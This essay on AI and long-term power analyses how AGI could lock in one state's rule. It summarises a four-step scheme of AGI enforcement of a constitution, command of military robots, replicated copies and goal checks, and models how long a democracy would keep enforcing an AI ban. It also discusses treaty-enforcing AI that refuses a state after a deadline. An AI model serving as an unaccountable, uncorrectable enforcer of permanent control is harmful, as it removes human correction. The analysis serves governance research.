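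A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that states can't solve separately. It would also remove the outside pressures that correct bad governments today. Bostrom points out that a stagnating country can now lose people to its neighbours, import their inventions or copy their reforms, and that other states may overtake or invade it. He adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

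In "AGI and Lock-In", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could provide that stability. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant state could do this:

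1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the constitution's enforcement as its goal.
2. Give it command of the police and military robots, or build robots that obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings on what it means.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions still have the same goals.

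Human institutions drift because people die and their successors want different things, but computers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy has a one in 1,000 chance of corruption each year. A single copy would last 1,000 years on average. If the system kept three copies, compared them every year and restored any that disagreed with the other two, most of the copies would be corrupted at the same time about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, this would happen about once in 100 million years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a hacker or a shared design flaw could corrupt several at once.

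People could also become more permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, police and army with the copies. A later ruler might not need surveillance if most of the population were AI systems he had designed to support him.

One state's dominance would be permanent only if the state defeated or absorbed every outside challenger, its leaders wanted permanence, and its AI stored its goals without error. The AI would also have to pursue a complicated goal as its designers intended, even in circumstances that nobody foresaw. This last premise is the weakest, because nobody can yet reliably give an AI such a goal. Reloading the original AI would only partly solve the problem. An AGI from 2035 would have to learn five centuries of history to understand a legal dispute from 2535, and learning it might change the AGI's judgement. If the AI did not pursue the intended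 goal, people would not necessarily be free, because it could make the wrong goals permanent instead.

"Permanent" may also be too strong a word. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

### How long would a democracy keep enforcing the ban?

The dominant state's order would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.1% to last 1,000 years on average. If the risk were 1% a year, it would have even odds of collapsing within about 69 years (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5).

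The United States would have 250 presidential elections in 1,000 years. Suppose that each one has the same chance of producing a government that abandons the ban on dangerous AI, and that nothing else can end it:

| Chance of abandonment at each election | Even odds of collapse after | Expected life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 years | 40 years | 7% |
| 5% | 54 years | 80 years | 28% |
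| 1% | 276 years | 400 years | 78% |
| 0.4% | 692 years | 1,000 years | 90% |

A 0.4% chance of abandonment at each election is a very demanding standard. Since 2016 the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Its security policy has been much steadier. It kept its policy of containing the Soviet Union from 1947 until 1991, through nine presidents and 11 presidential elections. But a policy with a 5% chance of being abandoned at each election would have a 57% chance of lasting through all 11, so containment's survival doesn't show that the risk was close to 0.4%.

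The test is harsh in one respect, because a lapse in enforcement might do no harm if the next government restored the ban before anyone built something dangerous. If only one lapse in five led to disaster, a 5% chance of a lapse would mean a 1% chance of disaster at each election, and the order's expected life would rise from 80 years to 400. But a coup, a war or an AI that its owners couldn't control could also end the order.

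A winner could try to protect the ban from ordinary politics by writing it into the Constitution. Even a constitutional ban might not last, since Americans adopted Prohibition by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

The yearly risk might also fall over time. MacAskill suggests that rulers could reach a "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. If each of these periods carries a 10% risk of failure, the regime has a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which add up to 1,270 years. With a steady 10% risk per decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000.

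This growing security would make the state's dominance last, but a democracy could achieve it only by steadily reducing what its voters could undo. Some such limits are reasonable, which is why most democracies have constitutions. But a government that can use the danger of AI to justify one limit can use it again to justify the next, and each limit makes the earlier ones harder to reverse.

### Custody with a deadline

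If one state's permanent rule is unacceptable and letting its dominance lapse is dangerous, the remaining option is for that state to hold power temporarily, as a custodian. In Forethought's "AGI and World Government", MacAskill and Rose Hadshar point out that the first AGI project's board would decide which instructions the AGI followed. Those decisions would bind everyone if the project became a de facto world government.

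They think this possibility strengthens the case for a time-limited coalition of democracies, though they say they aren't making an overall case for one. They want each member to have a fixed share of the votes, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise win control by multiplying its population. Although it would leave out most of the world's people, they prefer a coalition of democracies to a body that includes every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power. They add that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive multiplies it by only about another ten.

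MacAskill and Hadshar want excluded states to receive large benefits and believable assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, to discourage them from stealing the AI or attacking the project.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. China could join later with a smaller role. Non-members that followed the rules would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Permanent terms would have to replace the treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

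The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds, which the United States could just reach if all the other founders, with 15% between them, voted with it. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to off-switches, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The voting rules are therefore close to single-state leadership, but control of the hardware would be shared much more widely. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, because he now expects a milder intelligence explosion and thinks companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

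A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should expire after 19 years. If the custodian's authority expired after a fixed term, the ban on dangerous AI would expire with it. But if its authority continued until everyone agreed on new terms, the custodian could stay in power by refusing to agree. A better rule might transfer the off-switches and inspections to a body that members had chosen in advance, so that nobody would gain by stalling or walking out.

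### Why would a winner give up power?

MacAskill doubts that rulers would give up power voluntarily. Power helps people protect whatever they value, and they can easily persuade themselves that giving up power would be reckless because someone worse might take over. Longer lives would strengthen the temptation to keep power, since rulers could expect to enjoy it for centuries.

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a more hopeful account in *After Victory* (2001). A country that wins a major war can dominate the losers and its allies, withdraw, or use its temporary strength to build institutions that will still suit it when it is weaker. After 1945 the United States mostly built institutions, such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund. They limited its freedom, but they also gave other countries less reason to resist the postwar order. This exchange appeals most to a leading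 state that expects to decline, so a state that believed superintelligence had made its lead permanent would have much less reason to accept it.

The satellite consortium Intelsat is the clearest case of a leader giving up formal control on agreed terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, while Comsat, a private company created by the US government, managed the system. Talks on permanent terms began after five years, and the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40% of the votes. The United States had good reason to compromise because international calls needed ground stations abroad, which foreign governments controlled.

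The United States has also met deadlines for giving up territory. In 1934 Congress promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition, and the country became independent in 1946 despite a Japanese occupation. American farmers had lobbied for the law to reduce competition from Philippine sugar. In 1977 President Carter signed treaties to transfer the Panama Canal to Panama by the end of 1999, and the Senate approved them with one vote to spare. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal but honored the treaties as president, and the transfer took place on time. Even so, President Trump said in his January 2025 inaugural address that the United States was taking the canal back.

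Britain's occupation of Egypt is a warning that custody without an enforceable deadline can last for decades. British troops arrived in 1882 for what their government called a temporary stay, but the Suez Canal was too valuable to leave, and the last troops didn't go home until 1956.

In these cases the stronger country gave up control when keeping it had become expensive or when it still needed something from others. Superintelligence would be far more valuable than a canal and might make its owner far less dependent on others. Electoral competition could still provide a motive, because a president who expects the other party to win within a few years has a reason to limit the powers of the office before then. Turnover makes a democracy an unreliable enforcer, but it also makes a democracy more likely than a dictatorship to give up custody of superintelligence, as long as both parties still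 expect to lose sometimes.

### Security and the way out

Advanced AI could make one state's rule permanent, but it could also enforce that state's promise to give up power. Forethought suggests that countries might one day build their police and military AI to uphold a treaty between them, once they could inspect one another's systems well enough. If the treaty let one state rule only until a set date, the AI could refuse to obey that state afterward. But the state could remove the deadline if it could retrain the AI, and if nobody could retrain it, nobody could correct a mistake in the treaty.

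Requiring several governments to approve any change is a compromise between these extremes. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of supporting a good change and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one, independently of the others:

| Who must approve | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 20% | 80% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 91% |
| Seven of nine | 0.03% | 74% |
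| All nine | 0.00005% | 13% |

If someone proposed a bad change every year, the six-of-nine rule would fail the 0.1% test and the seven-of-nine rule would pass it. Requiring all nine to agree would be safer still, but it would block most good changes as well. A single state can't improve its odds this way unless it gives other governments a real veto. Even then, the figures assume that those governments judge independently, which would be difficult if the winner protected their borders and supplied their AI. Firmer control by the winner would also leave other governments with less say in when it should give up that control.
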